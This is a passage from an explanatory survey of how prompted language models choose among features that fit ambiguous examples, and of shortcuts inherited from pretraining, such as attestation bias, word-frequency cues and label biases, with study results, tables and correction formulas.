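A prompt can also steer a model without containing any examples. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for instructions that seem unrelated to a task but change how a model performs on it. One language model wrote 24 candidates, such as a persona or a ritual, and a filter removed any that used words related to the task. The researchers scored the rest on labelled questions, kept the best five, and had the same language model write variations on them. They repeated this for three rounds.

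Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2 percent correct across seven benchmarks with the prompts the researchers found, compared with 60.1 percent with the best general-purpose prompting method. Other prompts made it choose the first option on more than 99 percent of questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. When told to pick the first option, it did so on only 92.2 percent. The prompts mostly failed to achieve harder goals with this model. When told to answer arithmetic problems with a prime number, it did so 65.7 percent of the time, compared with only 15.4 percent with the best unrelated prompt.

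Some of these prompts were more relevant than they sound. To make models choose the first option, Batorski and colleagues had the language model write about coming first. When they used near-gibberish instead, Qwen3.5-27B chose the first option only 56.7 percent of the time, so the hint seems to have mattered. On GPQA, though, gibberish improved accuracy as much as readable prompts did (55.2 and 54.4 percent). The gibberish prompts still specified the answer format, which may explain part of the improvement.

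These prompts also qualify the argument from few examples because, although they contain no demonstrations, the researchers chose them for their scores on many labelled questions. Such a search can favor a prompt that happens to suit a particular model and dataset. The prompts generally did poorly when tested on other models and benchmarks. OLMo 3 7B solved 89.7 percent of a set of school arithmetic problems with a prompt chosen for those problems, but 14.2 percent with one chosen for medical questions.

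## Which feature a model follows when the examples fit several

When the labels are bare numbers and two features fit every demonstration equally well, which feature a model follows depends on what it learned before the prompt. Si, Friedman and colleagues measured this in 2023, using prompts like the one with positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews.

### How to measure a feature bias

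They treat each feature as a rule that gives every input the label 0 or 1. Let h₁ be the rule that comes with the dataset, such as sentiment, and h₂ an alternative, such as topic. In the demonstrations, both rules give the correct label, so y = h₁(x) = h₂(x). On the test items, the rules always disagree, so h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x). For either rule h, the h-accuracy is the share of test items on which the model's answer f(x) matches the rule:

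h-accuracy = (1 / N) · Σ I( f(x) = h(x) )

N is the number of test items, and I is 1 when the model's answer matches the rule and 0 otherwise. With two labels and two rules that always disagree, each answer matches exactly one rule, so the two h-accuracies add up to 100 percent. The difference between them is the feature bias.

Suppose the test set has 600 positive restaurant reviews, labeled 1 by sentiment and 0 by topic, and 600 negative film reviews, labeled 0 by sentiment and 1 by topic. A model answers 1 for 540 of the restaurant reviews and 0 for 560 of the film reviews. Its answers match sentiment on 1,100 of the 1,200 reviews (91.7 percent) and topic on the other 100 (8.3 percent). Its bias toward sentiment is the difference, about 83 percentage points.

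A score near 50 percent is harder to interpret because a model will get it whether it uses both features about equally, guesses, or always answers 1.

Si and colleagues put sixteen demonstrations in each prompt, eight per label, in random order. They averaged results over three such prompts, each tested on 1,200 items, and corrected for any general tendency of the model to favor one label word. They tested two versions of GPT-3, the base model davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002.

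### What the two versions of GPT-3 followed

The four tasks were classifying sentiment, natural language inference (with "neutral" and "contradiction" merged), judging whether online comments were toxic, and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model followed the dataset's rule. In the remaining cases, it followed the alternative.

| Dataset's rule | Alternative feature | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
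|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Length of the review | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| Sentiment | Final punctuation mark | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| Sentiment | Words in capitals | 92.0 | 98.4 |
| Sentiment | Topic (film or restaurant) | 56.1 | 92.4 |
| Entailment | Genre of the text | 11.5 | 65.9 |
| Entailment | Word overlap | 30.5 | 60.8 |
| Entailment | Length of the hypothesis | 47.7 | 72.7 |
| Entailment | Negation in the hypothesis | 58.1 | 65.3 |
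| Correct answer | Question word | 39.8 | 79.7 |
| Correct answer | Word overlap | 41.1 | 71.3 |
| Toxicity | Gender or sexuality mentioned | 47.9 | 45.9 |
| Toxicity | Words in capitals | 32.4 | 48.8 |

Both models almost always followed sentiment when the alternative was length, punctuation or capitals. When the alternative was topic, the base model followed sentiment only slightly more often than topic, while the instruction-tuned model followed it much more often.

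On inference and question answering, the base model tended to follow the shallower feature. In the word-overlap test, the examples fit two features: whether the first sentence entails the second, and whether the first contains all the words in the second. The base model followed overlap on 69.5 percent of the test pairs, compared with 39.2 percent for the instruction-tuned model. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed the model to similar tasks. But the two models also had different pretraining data, so the comparison can't show that instruction tuning caused the difference.

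The base model may have followed shallow features on inference because it couldn't recognize entailment. In another test, Si and colleagues changed half the demonstrations so that only entailment fitted all sixteen. The base model then followed entailment on about 53 percent of the test pairs, little better than chance. Its agreement with genre dropped from 88.5 to 46.6 percent and its agreement with overlap from 69.5 to 45.1 percent. The new examples apparently stopped it from following the shallow features but didn't enable it to recognize entailment. A high h₂-accuracy can therefore mean that a model detects only h₂, rather than that it detects both features and follows the wrong one.

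On toxicity, neither model had a clear preference between the dataset's rule and the group a comment mentioned, though the base model leaned toward capitals and length. Si and colleagues warn against concluding from this one dataset that the models treat social groups fairly.

### Changing the choice

A user can try to steer the model toward the feature they have in mind. Si and colleagues tested four changes to the prompt, one at a time:

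- **Label words.** They replaced "1" and "0" with words that hint at the feature, such as "short" and "long". Where no suitable words existed, they added a brief question such as "Overlap?" and used "yes" and "no".
- **Instruction.** A few sentences at the top of the prompt described the rule.
- **Explanations.** Each demonstration included the reason for its label, for example that the review ends with an exclamation mark and the answer is therefore 1. The model then wrote a similar reason for the test item before answering.
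- **Disambiguating demonstrations.** In half the demonstrations, the two rules disagreed and the label followed the intended one.

The table shows how often the models followed the intended feature on average, in percent. The columns for the dataset's rule leave out sentiment, which both models already followed.

| Change to the prompt | Base, toward dataset's rule | Instruction-tuned, toward dataset's rule | Base, toward alternative | Instruction-tuned, toward alternative |
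|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Label words | 51.4 | 66.2 | 62.5 | 54.9 |
| Instruction | 41.1 | 71.3 | 44.5 | 54.7 |
| Explanations | 53.9 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Disambiguating demonstrations | 52.4 | 68.5 | 65.5 | 51.6 |

Instructions barely affected the base model, which had no training in following them. For the instruction-tuned model, explanations did the most to promote the alternative feature, but even then it followed that feature only 64.3 percent of the time on average. The effect varied greatly between features, as the instruction-tuned model's agreement with six of the alternatives shows:

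| Task and alternative feature | No change | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Disambiguating demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, topic | 7.6 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 73.6 | 99.3 |
| Reviews, length | 1.4 | 72.3 | 18.9 | 57.4 | 23.9 |
| Reviews, final punctuation | 0.9 | 3.4 | about 15 | 49.5 | 2.0 |
| Inference, genre | 34.1 | 96.6 | 75.8 | 83.9 | 75.7 |
| Inference, length | 27.3 | 22.8 | 34.1 | 53.8 | 40.1 |
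| Inference, word overlap | 39.2 | 36.1 | 35.4 | 42.3 | 51.9 |

The model switched easily to topic despite its strong initial preference for sentiment, but it did not switch easily to punctuation. In the disambiguating demonstrations, punctuation matched all sixteen labels and sentiment matched only eight, no better than chance. The model still followed sentiment on 98 percent of the test reviews. More demonstrations of the same kind might have changed this, but the experiment used only sixteen.

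Si and colleagues conclude that models are difficult to steer toward features unrelated to meaning, such as length and overlap. They suspect that models have trouble recognizing overlap. They also point out that label words such as "government" and "fiction" are close in meaning to the texts they label, which gives the model another way to connect the two.

Their results suggest that the choice of label words matters too. Using "short" and "long" as labels raised agreement with length from 1.4 to 72.3 percent on reviews, from 54.1 to 79.7 percent on comments, and from 25.4 to 64.0 percent on question answering. Label words failed to promote length only on inference, where the labels were "yes" and "no" after the question "Shorter?". Those words also naturally answer whether one sentence follows from another, and Si and colleagues used the same two words to steer the model toward entailment.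 But the model also had to compare the lengths of two sentences on inference, so the label words may not be the whole reason.

The instruction for overlap had no such ambiguity. It told the model to answer 1 if every word of the second sentence appeared in the first, but agreement with overlap still fell slightly, from 39.2 to 35.4 percent. Perhaps the model couldn't check the words reliably without writing anything down, or perhaps the familiar two-sentence format led it to judge entailment anyway. A test in which only overlap varied would help distinguish these explanations.

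Label words can have such large effects because models have already learned what they mean. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave models with 1 to 12 billion parameters a few demonstrations with the label meanings reversed. By the paper's measure, the models never answered correctly under the reversed meanings. A prompt with the labels "short" and "long" benefits from meanings the model has already learned, while a prompt that labels praise "negative" requires the model to override them.

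A good description can in principle replace many examples. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026), the learner has to estimate five unknown numbers from noisy examples. For an ideal learner, a precise and fully reliable description of those numbers was worth about 106 demonstrations. Language models made far less use of precise descriptions than the ideal learner when they answered without reasoning first, but most came close to it with reasoning. The task was numerical, so it's unclear how far the result applies to a rule about word overlap.

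### Where the preferences come from

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how pretraining affects these preferences. They built 20 ambiguous tasks by pairing four linguistic features with five surface features. One linguistic feature was whether the main verb ends in "-ing", as in "Cats who eat mice are purring" but not "Cats who are eating mice purr". The surface features included whether a sentence contains "the", its length, and whether it is in title case. In each task's training data, both features predicted the label perfectly.

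They pretrained twelve RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also used the published RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on an estimated 30 billion words. They fine-tuned each model on the ambiguous tasks, then tested it on sentences where the two features disagreed. Their score runs from −1, for a model that always follows the surface feature, to 1, for one that always follows the linguistic feature. If a model gives both labels equally often on a balanced test, the score equals the difference between the two h-accuracies. On that basis, GPT-3's h-accuracies of 92.4 percent for sentiment and 7.6 percent for topic would give a score of about 0.85.

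Unlike the GPT-3 study, this experiment controlled for whether a model could learn each feature at all. Warstadt and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on every feature separately and excluded the cases where it failed to learn one. Most models learned most of the features, even with little pretraining, but they still tended to follow the surface feature when both features fit the examples. Only RoBERTa-base often followed the linguistic feature, and it was far from consistent. Models therefore needed much less pretraining to represent linguistic features than to rely on them.

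Models pretrained on more text also needed fewer examples to steer them toward the linguistic rule. Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1, 0.3 or 1 percent of the training examples with ones that fitted only that rule. Models pretrained on a billion words began to favor it between 0.1 and 0.3 percent, and models pretrained on 10 or 100 million words began to do so between 0.3 and 1 percent. Models pretrained on a million words never fully switched.

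However, RoBERTa-base differed from the smaller models in the kind of text it learned from as well as the amount. Its pretraining data included news and web pages, while theirs came only from Wikipedia and self-published books. The largest step in the comparison also depends on this single model.

Even without correcting examples, most models followed the linguistic feature over length, much as GPT-3 did with reviews, but they strongly favored title case over the linguistic feature. Schoch and Ji found that small prompted models can still learn to use length as a shortcut. The results they show in detail come from HANS and PAWS, two difficult tasks, and a model that struggles with the intended feature may be more likely to rely on another.

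Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. They propose that a model's choice depends on how easily it can extract each feature from its internal representations and on how much the training data count against the spurious one. To measure extractability, they train a classifier to detect the feature and calculate how many bits it would take to transmit the labels with the classifier's help. This is the minimum description length, or MDL. A feature that the classifier learns quickly and accurately has a low MDL. For an intended feature t and a spurious feature s, they define

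relative extractability of t = MDL(s) / MDL(t)

A ratio above 1 means that the intended feature is the easier one to extract.

They first tested a small network on sequences of ten numbers, where the spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the network learned the right rule when only 0.1 percent of the training examples contained a 2 without a 1. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept making mistakes even when a large share of the examples contradicted the spurious rule.

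They then fine-tuned language models to recognize grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of intended and spurious features. For each pair, they recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model performed almost perfectly. The easier the intended feature was to extract, relative to the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to reinforcement learning.

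These correlations are partly to be expected. To estimate the MDL of the intended feature in real sentences, Lovering and colleagues trained the model to separate sentences with both features from sentences with only the spurious one. The model has to learn the same distinction from the counterexamples in the main experiment, so if it is hard to learn in one setting, it will probably be hard in the other. Lovering and colleagues also say they haven't shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature.

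Both studies used fine-tuning, so their findings only partly carry over to prompts. A prompted model should also have a gap between representing a feature and relying on it, since fine-tuning and prompting both depend on the pretrained weights. But the amount of correcting evidence needed does not carry over. On one of Warstadt and colleagues' tasks, ten corrected examples among 10,000 switched RoBERTa-base to the linguistic feature, while eight among sixteen failed to switch GPT-3 from sentiment to punctuation. Fine-tuning changes the weights with each example, whereas prompting only adds the examples to the model's input.

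Si and colleagues note that extractability is also hard to apply to prompts. It seems unable to explain their results on its own. An exclamation mark at the end of a review is presumably at least as easy to detect as the review's sentiment, yet both GPT-3 models followed sentiment on more than 98 percent of the test reviews. A likelier explanation is that the model recognized a familiar task, since the web has many reviews with ratings but few sorted by their last character. Si and colleagues think task recognition is plausibly part of how in-context learning works, but they reach no conclusion about how the feature biases arise in pretraining.

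### Feature bias in newer models

Warstadt and colleagues compared separate models at the end of pretraining, so they couldn't see whether a preference grew steadily within one model. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, using saved checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model. In one test, the prompt had 32 correctly solved arithmetic problems whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, so both doing the arithmetic and counting upward fitted every example. For a final problem such as 68 − 62, arithmetic gives 6 and counting gives 33.

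The 32-billion-parameter model got 81 percent of these problems right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed stable throughout pretraining. A single additional training step barely affected the choice between the two rules. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

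Wen and colleagues believe that general and shallow mechanisms compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of pretraining influence which one the model uses. In a small experiment on a single task, they continued pretraining on data that had favored either arithmetic or counting in the original run. The model stayed with whichever rule the data had favored, but with randomly chosen data it switched back and forth between the two.

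The 32-billion-parameter model followed the intended rule more often than the 7-billion one. It could also often follow reversed labels for film reviews, where smaller versions kept to the usual meanings, so Krishna Kumar's result may not hold for larger models or longer prompts. But a checkpoint that did well on one dataset often did badly on another. With reversed labels, the correlation between checkpoints' scores on two collections of film reviews was only 0.43. Wen and colleagues suggest that the longer reviews contain more words like "happy" and "sad", which lead the model to return to the usual labels. A feature bias measured on one dataset and one checkpoint may therefore be a poor predictor of the bias on others.

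Models that accept images have feature biases too. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini with simple objects. A prompt might call a green cube a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", then ask for the name of a yellow cube. The model will answer "dax" if it goes by shape and "fep" if it goes by color. On average, the models moderately favored shape, as people do from an early age.

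The preference was usually stronger when the models saw photographs than when they read descriptions. With descriptions, the models were more likely to go by color if the text mentioned color first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the first feature as more important because people often mention the most useful detail first. The size and even the direction of these effects varied between models and tasks. A user could thus change which rule a model infers by writing "an object that has color red and shape cube" instead of naming the shape first.

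More informative examples still help newer models. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared ambiguous examples with ones that identify the task, using two Qwen models with 30 and 235 billion parameters. Accuracy was higher with the identifying examples on both tasks, and the advantage generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight. A limited search found no repeat of the full GPT-3 experiments on the leading models of 2026, and so no measurement of whether those models favor sentiment or topic, or entailment or overlap.

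### The user's intention

Whether any of these preferences is right depends on what the user wants. With the ambiguous reviews in its prompt, text-davinci-002 sorts by sentiment on 92.4 percent of the reviews where the two rules disagree, so it will be right on those reviews if the user wants them sorted by sentiment and wrong if the user wants them sorted by topic. How much this matters depends on how often the rules disagree on the user's own data.

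Instruction tuning can make a model less likely to follow the feature that some users intend. On the inference data, the base model followed genre 88.5 percent of the time and the instruction-tuned model 34.1 percent, so a person who wanted to separate government documents from fiction or telephone conversations would have done better with the base model. The instruction-tuned model was closer to what the dataset's creators wanted, which may well be what most users want.

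People also prefer some features over others when examples are ambiguous, and their preferences don't always match the model's. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave people and models two labelled sentences that fitted two rules, and an instruction with the name of the relevant feature blanked out. Most results were close to chance, as one would expect. But when the intended feature was negation and the alternative was a proper noun, the human participants got every answer right. Apparently they all assumed that the label depended on "not", and the models did not. Someone writing a prompt might likewise think that two examples make the task obvious when they leave it ambiguous for the model.

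A preference can also be hard to convey through examples when it conflicts with the model's own. *Right vs. Right* (2024) gave models dilemmas between two values, then used examples to indicate that the user favored the value the model had not chosen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched most often, in 44.1 percent of cases, followed by Llama 3 70B with 42.7 percent and GPT-4o with 40.0 percent. Stating the preference outright worked better than giving examples.

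Training can make models better at working out which rule a user means. In a second experiment, Tamkin and colleagues gave people and models up to twenty examples, enough to rule out one of the two features. The best instruction-tuned model did better than the people but worse than an ideal learner. Base models improved greatly after fine-tuning on prompts in which later examples resolved the ambiguity of earlier ones, even on features absent from the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on unambiguous prompts did not have this effect. Training on ambiguous prompts helps only if something in the prompt distinguishes the two rules. Until an example did so, even the ideal learner could only guess.

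## Shortcuts that are there before any example is shown

A model can follow a shortcut that isn't in its prompt. If it learned from general text that drinking and drug use often go together, it may report drug use for patients who only drink, no matter how carefully the user chooses the examples. The argument that learning from a few examples resists spurious correlations assumes that broad pretraining doesn't leave a model with shortcuts like this one.

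### How to detect an inherited shortcut

The simplest check is to give the model no demonstrations. Any shortcut it then follows must come from its earlier training or from the wording of the instruction. Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, using the social history sections of hospital notes. The model had to classify each patient's drug use as current, past, or none/unknown. Llama 3.1 70B wrongly reported drug use for 66.2 percent of patients whose notes recorded drinking but no drug use, and for 28.8 percent of those whose notes recorded neither.

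When Sakib and colleagues deleted the mentions of alcohol, the first figure fell to 55.2 percent. The mentions caused some of the errors, but most of the difference remained, perhaps because notes about drinkers differ in other ways. Three balanced demonstrations lowered the two error rates to 48.3 and 11.7 percent, which left a gap of about 37 points. The demonstrations made the model less likely to report drug use but did not weaken the link to alcohol. For smoking, however, the gap shrank from 31 to 18 points. Sakib and colleagues suspect that the link comes from pretraining, but they did not test this.

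Many base models can't do a task without demonstrations. In that case, experimenters can use demonstrations that omit or contradict the shortcut and see whether the model follows it anyway.

Another method is to remove the part of the input that should determine the answer. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) replaces every premise in SNLI with "Something is happening." A model that still predicts the original label must be getting it from the hypothesis. RoBERTa's accuracy in this test was 23.3 points higher on hypotheses with known artifacts than on those without. RoBERTa probably learned those artifacts in fine-tuning, but the same test works on a prompted model.

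### Familiar conclusions and common words

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, found two inherited shortcuts in natural language inference. They tested two base models, LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B, and text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model further trained by OpenAI to follow instructions. Their main dataset, Levy/Holt, pairs short sentences that each relate two named things, such as "Geysers are common to New Zealand" and "Geysers are found in New Zealand". They used only pairs in which one sentence entails the other but not the reverse, so recognizing a paraphrase wasn't enough.

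They call one shortcut attestation bias, the tendency to accept a hypothesis because the training text asserted it. They couldn't search the training data, so they asked each model separately whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. Then they replaced each premise with a random one about the same two things. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. After the swap, "entailment" was nearly always the wrong answer, although a manual check found that 9.6 percent of the new premises still entailed the hypothesis.

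GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" for 41.3 percent of the hypotheses it had judged true and 18.8 percent of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true barely helped. It still answered "entailment" for 39.0 percent of the hypotheses it had judged true and 17.6 percent of the others.

McKenna and colleagues also kept the original premises and changed the names, which doesn't affect whether one sentence follows from the other. GPT-3.5 recognized 92.3 percent of the entailments with the original names, 75.7 percent with placeholders such as "location X", 66.5 percent with rare names and 55.3 percent with common ones. The other two models also missed more entailments when the names were common. McKenna and colleagues conclude that models use names to retrieve memorized statements, and that a large amount of training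 text about something can make it harder for a model to draw new inferences about it.

The other shortcut depends on word frequency. "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", and "contains" is the more common expression. A model could therefore often guess the direction of an entailment from which sentence has the more common predicate. McKenna and colleagues estimated frequencies from Google's counts of phrases in books. With random premises and placeholder names, the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis had the more common predicate.

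The table shows the models' scores on unaltered Levy/Holt items, split by whether each shortcut gives the right or wrong answer. A score of 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Model | Familiar conclusion, shortcut right | Familiar conclusion, shortcut wrong | Common words, shortcut right | Common words, shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 42.1 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 |
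| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 63.3 | 53.0 |

These results don't prove that the models had memorized the hypotheses, because a model may label a statement true even if it never appeared in the training text. But the differences were about as large when McKenna and colleagues replaced each model's own answer about truth with a majority vote of the three models, so the effect isn't just a quirk of how each model answers that question.

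The prompts also contained four demonstrations with explanations, because LLaMA and PaLM did little better than chance without them. A model can't learn from four examples which statements about geysers or George Bush are true, so the attestation bias must come from earlier training. The origin of the frequency shortcut is less certain, because the four examples could happen to fit it. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) reports an even stronger attestation bias with no demonstrations. GPT-3.5 scored 82.0 where the bias gave the right answer and 0.0 where it gave the wrong one. For example, "If lions are fed on hay, then lions eat hay" goes against the bias because it is valid but has an unfamiliar conclusion.

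Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found the frequency shortcut in newer models too. They also found that in inference datasets, including MNLI, the verbs in entailed hypotheses are on average slightly more common than those in the premises. They then fine-tuned four models on valid inferences with counterfactual content and tested them on Levy/Holt. The figures are AUC scores in percent.

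| Model | Before, shortcut right | Before, shortcut wrong | After, shortcut right | After, shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

The three smaller models improved almost entirely on the items where the shortcut works. All four models already had the shortcut, and fine-tuning made them rely on it more. This fits the conclusion of the argument from few examples, that prompted models rely on shortcuts less than fine-tuned ones, but it conflicts with the premise that pretraining leaves models without shortcuts. However, most of these models had been trained further before the experiment, so the shortcut may not come from pretraining alone.

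Cheng and colleagues also explain why word frequency is a good clue to entailment. A specific verb usually entails a more general one, as "whisper" entails "talk", and general verbs are more common. In WordNet, a database of word meanings, the general verbs in such pairs were about three times as frequent as the specific ones. A model trained on ordinary text can therefore learn to predict entailment from frequency, a rule that is often right, without seeing an inference dataset.

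### Preferences for particular labels

Some inherited shortcuts affect the answer words. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, random words and asked it to label them as "hate" or "neutral". With random English words, it had no preference. With random words drawn from a dataset of tweets about half of which were hateful, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05. Fei and colleagues call this domain-label bias and define it as

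bias = ½ · Σ | P(y | random English words) − P(y | random words from the dataset) |

where the sum runs over the labels y. If "no preference" means 0.5 for each label, the bias for the tweets is ½ · (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45.

The model labelled most of the real tweets hateful, whichever demonstrations the prompt contained. It also guessed "hate" for random words from these tweets, which is understandable because some of those words may well be offensive. Fei and colleagues suggest a similar problem could arise with medical text, where ordinary clinical vocabulary may make a model favor "sick" over "healthy".

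Their remedy is to measure the preference and divide it out. They feed the model twenty random strings of words from the unlabelled test data, average the label probabilities, and choose the label with the highest ratio:

ŷ = argmax over y of P(y | x, C) / P̄(y | C)

Here x is the test input, C is the rest of the prompt and P̄ is the average for the random strings. Suppose GPT-J gives a tweet a probability of 0.90 for "hate" and 0.10 for "neutral". Dividing by the averages gives 0.90 / 0.95 = 0.95 for "hate" and 0.10 / 0.05 = 2 for "neutral", so the corrected answer is "neutral".

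On three tweet datasets with a large bias, more demonstrations didn't help GPT-3. Its average F1 score was 51.5 with no demonstrations, 47.4 with eight and 48.0 with sixteen. With the correction, the scores were 61.4, 61.8 and 63.1. Without the correction, larger versions of GPT-3 did no better than smaller ones. The correction also helped text-davinci-002, so instruction tuning had not removed the bias.

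An earlier correction used a single, seemingly neutral input such as "N/A", but Fei and colleagues found that this can introduce its own bias toward one label. In sentiment tasks, it pushed GPT-J's answers toward "positive".

### Links among task, feature and label

Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models*, argue that large models learn more complicated shortcuts than fine-tuned models do. A model fine-tuned on one task can link a feature directly to a label, such as word overlap to "entailment". A model trained on many tasks also has to identify the task, so its shortcuts link task, feature and label. If so, making the task or the labels harder to recognize in the prompt should make the model less likely to use the shortcut.

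They tested this on ChatGPT with 1,000 HANS items, half of them entailment. Some prompts described the task and others just showed the two sentences. The labels were either "yes" and "no" or arbitrary symbols such as "A4" and "B6". In the table, the drop is accuracy on entailment items minus accuracy on non-entailment items, and "none" means the model did at least as well on non-entailment items.

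| Prompt | 4 demonstrations: accuracy | Drop | 16 demonstrations: accuracy | Drop | 64 demonstrations: accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task described, yes/no | 72.4 | 20.3 | 72.4 | 23.1 | 76.2 | 24.8 |
| No description, yes/no | 70.0 | 18.8 | 71.0 | 28.8 | 77.0 | 2.4 |
| No description, symbols | 58.1 | none | 65.6 | 1.6 | 76.1 | 0.5 |
| Task described, symbols | 44.7 | none | 69.1 | 0.2 | too long | |

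Symbols nearly eliminated the drop, but the model then needed many demonstrations to work out the task. Sun and colleagues' best compromise was to use symbols throughout and describe the task only in the first demonstration. With four demonstrations, this gave 73.7 percent on HANS with no drop. On PAWS, compared with the usual prompt, it raised accuracy from 79.5 to 85.3 percent and cut the drop from 21.7 to 6.0 points.

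The demonstrations came from HANS itself, so about half of them contradicted the overlap rule. Examples taken from MNLI would rarely include such counterexamples and might not bring the same benefit. The counterexamples also make the first row of the table more surprising, because about thirty of them in the prompt did not reduce the drop at all when the task was described and the usual labels were used.

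The drop may not come from word overlap, though. Every HANS item has complete overlap, so a model that favored the word "yes" regardless of overlap would produce the same pattern, and replacing "yes" with a symbol would remove it. Testing items with little overlap would separate the two explanations. Without that comparison, the experiment is good evidence that the model already has a preference among familiar label words, but weaker evidence that it has stored a link between those words and overlap.

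### A planted link between surnames and personal details

With real training data, researchers can rarely be sure which correlations a model has seen. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* by generating 20,000 fictional people with six attributes each, including a birth city, a university and an employer. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the program chose it at random. They pretrained small GPT-2-like models on descriptions of half the people, fine-tuned them to answer questions, and varied ρ while keeping everything else the same.

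As ρ rose, the models gave more confident false answers that matched the surname. Wang and colleagues tried to detect these answers with several measures of the models' uncertainty and with classifiers trained on their internal activity. Some methods worked well at ρ = 0, but most did poorly at ρ = 0.9. The results were similar when they gave the same kind of data to SmolLM2-1.7B, a model pretrained on ordinary text.

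They also taught models to answer "I don't know" to questions about people who had not appeared in training. With a stronger link, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and recalled fewer facts about people they had seen. Models with a billion parameters did no better than smaller ones. The loss of recall is surprising, because guessing from the surname would usually be right at high ρ. The refusal examples used the same surnames, so they may have taught the models to refuse questions they could have answered.

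Wang and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to explain why confidence fails as a warning sign. Each label is either +1 or −1. In one region of the input space, a visible feature predicts the label 99 percent of the time, and elsewhere the label is random. The best prediction is the average label:

- where the feature predicts +1: 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98
- where the feature predicts −1: 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98
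- where the label is random: 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

A detector flags an answer as unreliable when the answer's absolute value is below some threshold τ. For any τ below 0.98, the detector will accept answers about unseen cases in the predictable region, even though the model has no information about those particular cases. Wang and colleagues prove that some regression models approach this behavior as the training set grows, even when they fit every training example exactly. A model that only memorized would be easy to check, since its output would be close to zero for any new case, but it wouldn't generalize.

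In the mathematical model, however, a confident guess about an unseen case is right 99 percent of the time. That confidence is reasonable when the user wants the best guess, but it misleads a user who wants to know whether the model has stored the fact. A surname shortcut does the most harm to people who don't fit the pattern, because the model's guesses about them will be just as confident.

To look for the same effect in existing models, Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. They ran each question ten times on GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and took each model's most common answer. As a stand-in for ρ, they divided the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the things named in the question and those named in the answer by the number that mention either. When this ratio was higher, the models rated their answers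 as more certain and repeated them more consistently, and false answers from the two smaller models were harder to detect. This evidence is only correlational, since things that appear together in many articles may differ in other ways from things that don't.

Other work has been more successful at detecting when a model relies on its memory. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a method based mostly on internal signals distinguished use of memory from use of a supplied text with AUC scores of 0.71 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for older methods. But a remembered answer can be right, so detecting use of memory doesn't show whether the model used a shortcut.

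### Where inherited shortcuts come from

An inherited shortcut can have at least three sources. It may reflect regularities in general text, such as the higher frequency of general verbs. It may come from benchmark data that ended up in the pretraining text along with its artifacts. Or the model may have learned it in instruction tuning, which often includes older datasets with known artifacts. Different comparisons would help to identify each source:

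| Source | Expected pattern | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The base model has the shortcut, even on newly written items | Models pretrained on text with and without the regularity |
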